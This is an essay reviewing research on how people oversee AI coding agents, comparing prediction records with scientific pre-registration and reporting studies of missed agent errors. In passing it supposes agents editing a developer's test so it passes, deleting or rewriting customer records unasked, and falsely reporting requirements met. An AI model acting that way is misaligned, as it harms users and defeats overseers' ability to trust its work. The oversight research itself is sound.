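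Developers can also agree on tests with an AI before they look at its code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called TiCoder. The developer describes a function, and an AI writes several versions of it along with some possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and chooses the test that comes closest to having half the versions pass and half fail. It shows the developer that test, asks whether the result is right, and discards the versions that don't match her answer.

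The researchers tested this on 15 people, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each person did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to say which version of the code, if any, was correct. The first assistant showed all five versions straight away. The second showed two proposed tests and asked people to confirm or reject the result in each. The third showed the same inputs but asked people to supply the results themselves.

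| Measure | No tests | Confirm or reject the result | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Only the assistant that asked people to confirm tests significantly raised accuracy compared with no tests, but both test-based assistants significantly reduced reported workload. The differences in time could be due to chance.

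With 15 judgments per assistant, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because TiCoder removed one or two wrong versions after people answered correctly, and it is easier to pick the right version out of three or four than out of five. All the participants who used the tests saw them before the code, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done equally well seeing them afterwards.

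In the most accurate group, the AI proposed the expectations and the developers only endorsed or rejected them. This was easier than one would think from the accuracy figures. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer confirmed it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3.

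Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have confirmed 3 if the AI had proposed it. But in another task, where both proposed tests had the wrong result, everyone rejected them, so people were not simply approving whatever they saw. It probably helped that each test was a single line. A plan for a large change gives an overseer far more to check, and she may find it much easier to approve without thinking.

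Mistakes in a test also do more harm than mistakes in a forecast. When someone mistakenly told TiCoder that the missing number was 3, it discarded the correct code. A developer who wrongly predicts which file an agent will edit only has to look at a file she might otherwise have skipped.

### When the agent writes the tests

A developer who wants tests before code can now ask the agent to write both. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested this on 100 real bugs from open-source Python projects, measuring the share of previously passing tests that failed after the agent's change. With ordinary instructions, 6.1% failed. When the researchers told the agent to write tests first, the figure rose to 9.9%. When they also gave it a list of the existing tests relevant to each file, the figure fell to 1.8%. The agent fixed about 30% of the bugs in all three conditions.

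The first result, which Alonso and colleagues call a paradox, depends on four changes that broke every test and accounted for 683 of the 799 failures in the test-first condition. The share of changes that broke at least one test was almost the same in all three conditions, between 30% and 33%. The agent also used a small, compressed model that could run on consumer hardware, and a stronger one might follow the test-first instructions better. Still, it seems plausible that an agent benefits more from knowing which requirements to check than from a general procedure.

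*Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 code changes involving tests and found that AI had written 16.4% of the changes that added tests. The AI's tests covered about as much of the code as people's did. However, *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents often put working code ahead of thorough testing, and that nearly a third of the ag ​ents' accepted changes needed bug fixes or restructuring later.

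Coverage measures only which lines of code run during a test. The developer's test would cover the same lines if it required two charges of $15 instead of one. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications and concludes that getting the expected result right and detecting faults both remain open problems. Running a test and repairing any errors helps to make it work, but a working test may still require the wrong result.

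This is a particular problem when the same agent writes the code and the tests. If the agent mistakenly makes customers who change plans pay for the whole month again, its code may charge $60 and its test may require $60, so the test will pass. An agent that can edit the developer's own test can also make it pass by changing the expected charge. The developer can prevent this by denying the agent permission to edit the file, but she then has to write the test herself or check it carefully. If she does neither, a passing test shows only that the agent's code and test agree.

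### Specifications written before the agent starts

In spec-driven development, developers write down what they want before an agent writes any code, usually as a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Most of this is prose, so a computer can't check code against it as strictly as it can by running tests. But a specification can cover things that are hard to test, such as which parts of the system the agent should leave alone.

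*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for writing these documents. It mainly warns that agents fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, often without noticing that information is missing. If the developer doesn't say what should happen to customers whom the bug has already overcharged, the agent may rewrite their records on its own. A specification gives her a chance to notice the gap before any code exists.

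*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on online discussions, 266 active projects and interviews with 21 practitioners to describe how people use the method. Practitioners said that agents behaved more reliably, but that planning and review took more work. Many used specifications mainly for new features, so a bug fix like the developer's might not get one.

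Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individuals may benefit from writing specifications because they have to clarify what they want before they delegate. That would be an argument for writing almost anything in advance, including a prediction. But the evidence for the benefits is what 21 interviewees said, and eight of them had built tools for spec-driven development. The researchers did not measure whether people who wrote specifications caught more of an agent's errors.

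Agents often help to write the specification too, which brings back the problem of endorsement. A developer can produce a specification in minutes by talking to the agent that will carry it out, and may then approve assumptions she would not have made. Careful review could catch some of them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes four projects in which first reviews reported a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents or other pieces of work. The projects had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these problems would have caused harm or come to light later anyway.

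The same paper describes a project in which an agent wrote a specification and repeatedly checked it against the code. Over 31 rounds, this process fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. The number of defects that remained would be more informative than the number fixed, since each round could only compare the code with the agent's own specification.

### Harm that nobody thought to rule out

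A test can catch a violation of any requirement written into it. The developer's test will catch the double charge whether she, a colleague or an agent reintroduces it, but it won't catch the database script. The agent could fix the calculation, delete a month of payment history and still pass, especially since tests usually run on made-up data rather than the company's real records. Developers who take passing tests as proof that the code is correct would miss the deletion.

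She could add a test that counts the payment records before and after the change, but only if it had occurred to her that the agent might delete some. Her prediction record requires less foresight because it lists only the two files she expected the agent to change. A change to any other file is a mismatch, even if it does something she never imagined.

She could also make the list of files a requirement and have a program block changes to any other file. The program would reliably check every change, but it would also block a sound repair in the currency library that several products share. If she kept the list as a prediction, it would only prompt her to look at the repair.

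Neither the test nor the list would help if the fault were in a file she expected the agent to change. Suppose the agent's new code rounds every part-month charge up to the next dollar. The customer in her test owes exactly $15, so the test passes, and the agent has edited only the files she named. Customers who change plans on other days will pay up to a dollar too much, and few are likely to complain.

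## The record of pre-registration in science

The developer's test catches the double charge because a computer checks the code against it on every run. In science, people have to make the comparison themselves. Researchers who pre-register a study post a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see the data, and anyone can later check the published paper against it. Because many plans and papers are public, other researchers have been able to count how often scientists follow their plans.

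### Choosing the outcome afterwards

Suppose a team tests a drug that does nothing and measures 20 unrelated outcomes, such as blood pressure and days in hospital. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team can then write a paper about that outcome and omit the others. Every number in the paper would be correct, but readers couldn't tell that the team had measured 19 other outcomes.

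Researchers can report their results selectively, try several analyses until one gives a significant result (p-hacking), or present an explanation they thought of afterwards as the hypothesis they set out to test (HARKing, for "hypothesizing after results are known"). None of this requires dishonesty because, through hindsight bias, people can come to believe that they expected the result all along.

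Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace pre-registration to the logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that scientists should state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. A 1997 US law was the first to require registration of clinical trials, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychologists became much more concerned about the problem pre-registration addresses after a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people could see into the future. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recount that critics noticed Bem's methods resembled those of many mainstream studies.

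A registered report goes further than pre-registration. The authors send a journal their question, hypotheses and methods before doing the research, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Authors therefore have much less to gain from a positive result. Reviewers later check that the authors met these conditions, but can't reconsider whether the study was worth doing. Authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them clearly.

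### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

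Twelve of the later trials also reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin point out that almost half of the later trials might therefore have claimed success if the investigators had not declared a main outcome in advance. That would have brought the success rate close to its earlier level.

But registration wasn't randomly assigned, and much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials.

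The later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list were also less likely to measure outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured but only 4 of the 25 later ones did. Drugs can often improve such measures without preventing heart attacks or deaths. The change in outcomes probably explains only part of the drop in trials showing a benefit, because the share also fell among trials that counted illnesses or deaths, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

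The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fall to the registry. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened, so many probably registered partway through. Their investigators may have fixed the main outcome in an internal protocol years earlier. I think the results on other outcomes are decent evidence that declaring one outcome in advance matters, but the fall from 57% to 8% is a poor estimate of how much it matters.

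### Registered reports and ordinary papers

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate would be suspicious even without the comparison. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, so if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study met that target, about 80% of papers would report success. Some failures must be going unreported, because journals reject them, researchers never submit them, or p-hacking turns them into successes.

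The comparison can't show how much of this is prevented by registered reports, since researchers chose whether to use the format. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that people may save their riskier hypotheses for a journal that has promised to publish, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, adds that Scheel and colleagues did not match the two groups by journal or topic. O'Mahony paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. This matching accounts for differences between fields, but not for how bold or careful the researchers were.

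A registered report combines pre-registration with a guarantee of publication. Studies of pre-registration without the guarantee have had mixed results. Wiseman and Watt found significant results in 16% of pre-registered parapsychology studies and 46.6% of others. In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of pre-registered papers and 56% of the rest. They call this difference negligible, although the hypothesis failed outright in 28% of the pre-registered papers, compared with 15% of the rest.

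van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 others and found no clear difference in how often results were significant or how large the effects were. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 people compared with 537. The researchers concluded that pre-registration "did not appear to prevent P hacking".

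If the benefits of registered reports come mostly from the guarantee of publication, these reports offer little support for asking overseers to record predictions. The developer doesn't need a journal to accept her note, and nobody will reject her work because the agent surprised her.

### Vague plans, silent changes and late registration

Many pre-registered plans are too vague for readers to tell whether researchers followed them. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 published meta-analyses with their plans on 23 decisions that could affect the results. The median plan covered 13 of them. Only 37% of the plans explained how to check for publication bias, and 4% gave the formula for calculating effect sizes. All 100 papers departed from their plans, with a median of nine departures, eight of them undisclosed.

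These numbers may make the authors look worse than they were. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted a departure whenever the paper described a decision that the plan had left out, and they did not test whether any departure changed a conclusion. An audit of light therapy reviews, *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026), found discrepancies in only 29 of 129 reviews and major ones in 6. The fields may differ, but the audits also used different methods, and the count depends heavily on how an auditor treats decisions that the plan left out.

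Omitting the hypothesis from a registration is a particular problem. Bennett and colleagues found 134 pre-registered papers that stated a hypothesis. For 80 of them the registration contained no hypothesis, and for 13 it contained a different one, so in at least 69% of cases the registration did not show that the authors had predicted what they said they had. Another 12 papers left out a registered hypothesis, and in 7 of those the results had not supported it. Some authors may have added a hypothesis only because they felt that a journal's guidelines required one, but readers would still take it for a prediction.

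Even when a plan contains hypotheses, readers may disagree about what they are. O'Mahony cites an earlier study in which agreement on the number of hypotheses in a pre-registration was as low as 14%. More comprehensive templates seem to help. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed 300 studies and found that such templates typically produced plans that another researcher could follow more easily.

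A change to a registered plan can seem reasonable and still affect the results. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* (2026) describes a review of teenage drinking whose authors said they had left out data from 2020 onward because of the pandemic. Critics opened the raw data file and found that the authors had decided this after registering their plan. According to a note in the file, the decision also changed the direction of the results for some records. The published review mentioned neither fact. The critics could discover this because the authors had shared their data, which many researchers don't do.

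Other researchers register too late. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, by Jones, Adams and colleagues, describes a set of 419 clinical trial manuscripts. Of these, 135 came from trials that were registered only after they began enrolling patients, and 33 came from trials that had not been registered. Authors can also revise a plan that they posted on time. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found 35 meta-analyses whose authors had updated the plan after completing the study or submitting the paper. The changes may have been innocent, but at that stage an author can make the plan match whatever happened.

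### Who makes the comparison

Peer reviewers could catch many of these problems, but most don't check the registration. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* (Syed) examines 201 pre-registered papers with public reviews. Bennett and colleagues report that 18% of the reviewers or editors in that study mentioned the pre-registration and 10% discussed how it related to the paper.

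Jones and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether showing reviewers a study's registered plan would make published papers match it more often. Thirteen medical journals began, in random order, to send reviewers a sheet with the study's registration date and registered main outcome, which editors could also see. Among the published papers, the main outcome matched one registered before the study began in 40 of 105 (38%) without the sheet and 27 of 68 (40%) with it.

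The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and reviewers could only partly do the task it set them, because 56 of the 173 published papers came from trials that had registered late or not at all, which no revision could fix. Still, it is the closest thing in science to a test of whether showing an overseer a prediction record helps, and it found no benefit. The sheet apparently gave reviewers the facts without requiring them to say whether the paper matched. Similarly, a developer can have her old note open in another window without having to say whether the agent's actions match it.

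Software could reduce the work of comparing plans with papers. RegCheck, a tool that Cummins and colleagues built, finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they differ on each point the user has chosen. In an invented example, it flags a diabetes trial that planned to exclude patients with a kidney function score below 30 but excluded those below 45, a difference a reader could easily miss. It can also return "insufficient evidence" when one document doesn't address a point. It shows the quotations so that a person can check the verdict and decide whether the difference matters. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating its accuracy.

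### Whether visible departures are good enough

Defenders of pre-registration don't expect people to follow every plan exactly. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, say that sticking to a plan is sometimes impossible and not always desirable, but that readers will assume the authors followed it unless told otherwise. Bennett and colleagues, for example, openly departed from the plan for their own audit. They had planned to double-check 10% of their data, but that check turned up more disagreements than they were comfortable with, so they checked all of it and explained why. They had also predicted that 15–25% of the papers would be pre-registered, and reported that the figure was 10%.

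Disclosing a departure from a pre-registered plan lets readers judge it, but doesn't undo the effect of choosing an analysis after seeing the data. *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) cites a survey in which 83% of respondents accepted disclosed departures, though they disagreed about how far these could go. The paper treats such departures as a form of selective reporting. Researchers report a planned analysis regardless of its result, but they may choose to report an unplanned one because of the result they got, so the usual statistics can overstate the strength of the evidence. The paper proposes corrections that account for this choice.

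Some critics doubt that pre-registration and similar reforms improve the underlying science very much. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, calls them necessary but insufficient, because a field could produce replicable findings without coming to understand anything. Fixed plans don't seem to make research duller, though. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment in which 353 scientists rated registered reports as more rigorous than comparable papers and about as novel and creative.

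There is little good evidence to help settle the argument. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) reviewed 105 studies of pre-registration, data sharing and similar reforms, and only five were randomized experiments.

### What an overseer could borrow

The failures in science suggest some fairly easy precautions. The developer could save her note in a system that timestamps it and prevents later edits. If she changes her mind while the agent is working, she can add a dated correction with her reason and leave the original in place. Her note should be specific enough for a colleague to tell whether the agent's work matches it, and she should decide in advance whether a change the note doesn't mention counts as a mismatch. The two audits of reviews show how much that decision can affect the number of mismatches.

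Someone other than the developer, or a program, should also compare her prediction with what the agent did, and should be required to record a result. The developer wants to finish the task, so she has a reason to dismiss a discrepancy as trivial. Her temptation is probably weaker than a scientist's, though, because she only has to admit that the agent did something she hadn't foreseen, while a scientist who departs from a plan has to admit to changing it.

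None of this shows that a prediction record would keep the developer attentive. Pre-registration restrains scientists because other people may read the plan, sometimes years later, and a single plan can cover years of work. The developer might write several notes in an afternoon that nobody else ever opens, and she has to stay alert through hours of reviewing. Cummins and colleagues think that even some scientists fail to report departures from their plans because they never noticed them.

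## What is observed when people oversee AI agents

A developer who supervises a coding agent has to judge its work many times a day, usually while trying to get something else done, whereas scientists may have years to compare a paper with its registered plan. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well people who oversee agents catch their mistakes. None of the studies asked people to write down a prediction first, so the results show how much room there is for improvement but not whether recording predictions would help.

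### Approving commands and rejecting plans

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People may well read plans more carefully than commands, since plans come up less often and determine more of what the agent does. But the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at spotting bad plans. Developers may also reject a plan because they prefer another design or realise from reading it that they asked for the wrong thing. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would still approve about 61% of the faulty ones. Measuring error detection would require comparing how often people reject faulty plans and sound ones,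 a comparison Anthropic doesn't report.

Anthropic tested how people approve commands, using a case where the right answer was known. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

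The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. One would expect this decline if approving becomes a habit. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

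The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Not knowing this makes the result more believable, because people who expect a dangerous command will look for one. But they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so developers at work would probably catch more than 13.6%. A clearly dangerous command, however, is about the easiest fault for an overseer to spot. The script that rewrites customer records in the billing example would be much harder to recognise as a problem.

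The comparison with auto mode covers only the dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a check's value also depends on how often it stops harmless work. Anthropic gives only indirect evidence about this. For example, about one session in ten at Gusto, a customer, included a block. Anthropic also sells the product and commissioned the test.

Recording a prediction might have given some testers a reason to pause. A tester who had predicted that the agent would edit two files and run the tests, for example, would have had reason to question a command that deletes a directory. But the testers missed commands that were obviously dangerous even without a prediction, which suggests that most of them were not reading the prompts. For people who don't read the prompts, a prediction would help only if software compared it with the command.

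### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Silent defects are harder to catch than a dangerous command, which is visible to anyone who reads it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people catch such defects. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed the check, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

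Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had accepted the code without checking it.

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
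| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

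One of the tasks resembles the developer's billing bug. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect and still didn't notice it. Writing "balance should be 0" before running the refund test would probably have made the wrong number harder to overlook. This is the study's best argument for writing expectations down, but the expectation here is a requirement, like the check at the end of an automated test, rather than a prediction of what the agent will do.

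Predicting the agent's actions would have helped participants catch few if any of these defects. The agent had one function to write and put it in the expected place, so any sensible prediction of which files it would change, and by how much, would have been right. To catch the refund error, participants needed to ask what the code should do with a refund.

After the first three of six tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, but they did not check more often. One participant said that failing a task had made the questions seem like a trap. The feedback barely changed their confidence on silent-defect tasks, which averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

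A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task that had failed its check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the difference is real, an overseer whose prediction doesn't match the agent's work might inspect that change closely, then relax again after the next sound one.

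Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success. People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

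The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of them in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one. The tasks were also tiny compared with the work of current agents, which can change dozens of files at once. With a change of that size, overseers would probably struggle more to think of the right test and be more tempted to rely on the checks that already pass.

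### Errors in an agent's trace

Some agents work in a web browser and leave a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. The overseer has to work out from the trace whether the agent's answer is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task using an experimental agent called Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

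In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising a finished trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks' difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is consistent with the gap. An agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong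 price from a page.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace, and compared it with a version of the original display. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. They caught errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

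The ticks in the new interface may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent reported meeting it in its trace, even if the report was wrong, so participants could see a green tick beside an unmet requirement. The study had 12 participants, so its estimates of these differences are imprecise. Still, the result is another reason not to compare predictions with the agent's own account of its work, since a false match could leave the overseer more confident than if she had made no prediction.

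### How developers oversee agents at work

Unlike laboratory participants, who have to review whatever researchers give them, developers can choose where to spend their effort. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the 17 developers they interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. They set limits and wrote standing instructions before a task, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. They split large tasks into small pieces, partly to make each piece easy to test. One developer personally wrote the most important lines of code when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem.

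Much of this preparation relies on forecasts that nobody writes down. Developers based their limits on failures they had already met or could imagine. One described having a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right, which helped in guiding it. Someone with that knowledge could probably write a useful prediction in a minute or two. Instead, developers mostly turn their expectations into instructions. If the agent then does something odd that no instruction covers, they have no written prediction to help them notice it.

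The interviews dealt more with reviewing than with any other kind of oversight. Some developers were very thorough. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later make decisions that relied on the developer's exact knowledge of the code. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the agent's summary for anything unusual. They also tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

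Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as reasonable adaptations to having more material than anyone could review, which seems fair. But the experiment with silent defects shows how relying on tests can go wrong. Predictions are also harder to record when people trust an agent with work they don't know well. A developer who doesn't know Go can say which files the agent should change, but little about what the code should look like.

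Predictions may work better when a developer asks for corrections after a review. Developers complained that whenever they asked an agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed something else. By that stage, a developer knows the code and has asked for a narrow change. If she asked for a fix to a rounding function, she could predict that only that function will change, and she would be right nearly every time if the agent keeps to her request.

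These interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished in a few minutes, so they had little reason to watch the agents work. People who now leave agents running for hours may have more reason to check on them, but also more to read when they do.

### Plans and previews that the agent writes

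An agent's plan is the closest thing most overseers have to a written expectation. In Claude Code, the agent presents a plan and the user approves or rejects it. Magentic-UI lets people edit the plan before work starts and prompts them for approval before any irreversible action. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses plans to steer agents that operate graphical interfaces, where an unexpected dialog box can lead an agent away from what the user wanted. AMBIPOM, a prototype described in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), lets people make broad or targeted changes to a plan they develop with a language model.

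People can influence an agent's work by editing its plan, but they usually start from the agent's version. Suppose the fourth step of the agent's plan for the double-charging bug is "repair affected customer records". The developer reads it, finds it sensible and leaves it in. When the agent later produces a database script, the script matches the plan, so nothing prompts her to look at it closely. If she had written down what she expected the agent to do before reading the plan, the fourth step would not have matched her note, and she would have noticed it before the agent touched any records.

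*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people several possible futures before they approve an action. In one example, an agent wants to book a flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows a 30% risk of delay and offers a later flight for $50 more. This could help people foresee consequences they would never have thought of. But the agent also writes these forecasts, and He and Lim acknowledge that a language model may leave out important details or be too optimistic. They have not tested the idea with users.

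The TiCoder results suggest that, for single-line tests, endorsing an expectation can work at least as well as writing one. But a plan for a large task may rest on unstated assumptions.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on the problem. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI must have assumed in making one of its steps. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group answered neither.

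People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered what might happen accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In one of the paper's statistical models, that question is associated with less accurate feedback than no question. The same model implies that people did better on the tasks with errors, which contradicts the raw results, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards.

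The question about what might happen is more like a prediction than the other question, and it produced the worst results, which is discouraging. But participants answered it after they had seen the plan and the draft and given a first opinion of both. It also asked about an imaginary change to the plan, so nobody could check the answers later. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of making predictions that can be checked.

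*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a form for recording forecasts before an organisation deploys an agent. Users and developers each record what benefits they expect in time, quality, risk and cost, and how confident they are. The form also deducts the cost of human oversight from the expected benefits. A completed form would give the organisation a dated forecast that could be checked against the results. But the forecast would concern whether the agent is worth having, and would not help anyone notice an unexpected change in a particular task.

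No published tool or trial appears to ask overseers to predict an agent's actions before they see its plan. This is a little surprising, because the software would be simple. A coding tool could ask the developer to list the files they expect the agent to change before it displays the plan, then highlight any differences. Companies may expect their customers to find this annoying, and many probably would.

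### The pre-commitment proposal

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to recommending a prediction record. They argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills and attention it requires, and that agent developers should design against this. They expect pre-commitment, in which users record their own view first, to prevent anchoring and leave a record that others can audit.

The cited evidence is the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Ehsan and colleagues about harms to workers that show no obvious symptoms at first. The meal experiment only weakly supports pre-commitment in particular, because its analysis pooled people who answered first with people in two other forcing designs.

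Pre-commitment suits a single decision better than a whole task. Before the agent suggests what to do about customers the bug has already overcharged, the developer could write "refund them and leave the payment history alone". That takes a few seconds and gives her something to compare with the agent's recommendation. Working out her own fix for the entire bug would take far longer.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other measures that could accompany a written commitment. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so the overseer can judge related actions side by side. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output, as airport security services do with images of weapons in baggage scans, and give overseers a break when they start to miss them. It could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as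 much.

The paper warns that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to improve their score. Prediction records have the same weakness, because developers rewarded for accurate predictions would soon learn to predict only what was almost certain to happen.

Careless approval may also affect the agents. Companies can train agents on people's approvals, and if tired overseers approve any plan that reads smoothly, training could produce agents that write smooth plans whether or not the plans are sound. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not measure it. Written predictions might provide a better training signal, because each approval would come with some evidence of what the overseer had understood.

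Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting overseers to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since people rarely study them in detail and can become anchored to them. These are reasonable arguments for trying something new, but this is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested pre-commitment or any of the other measures with people who oversee agents.

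### Leaving routine approvals to automated checks

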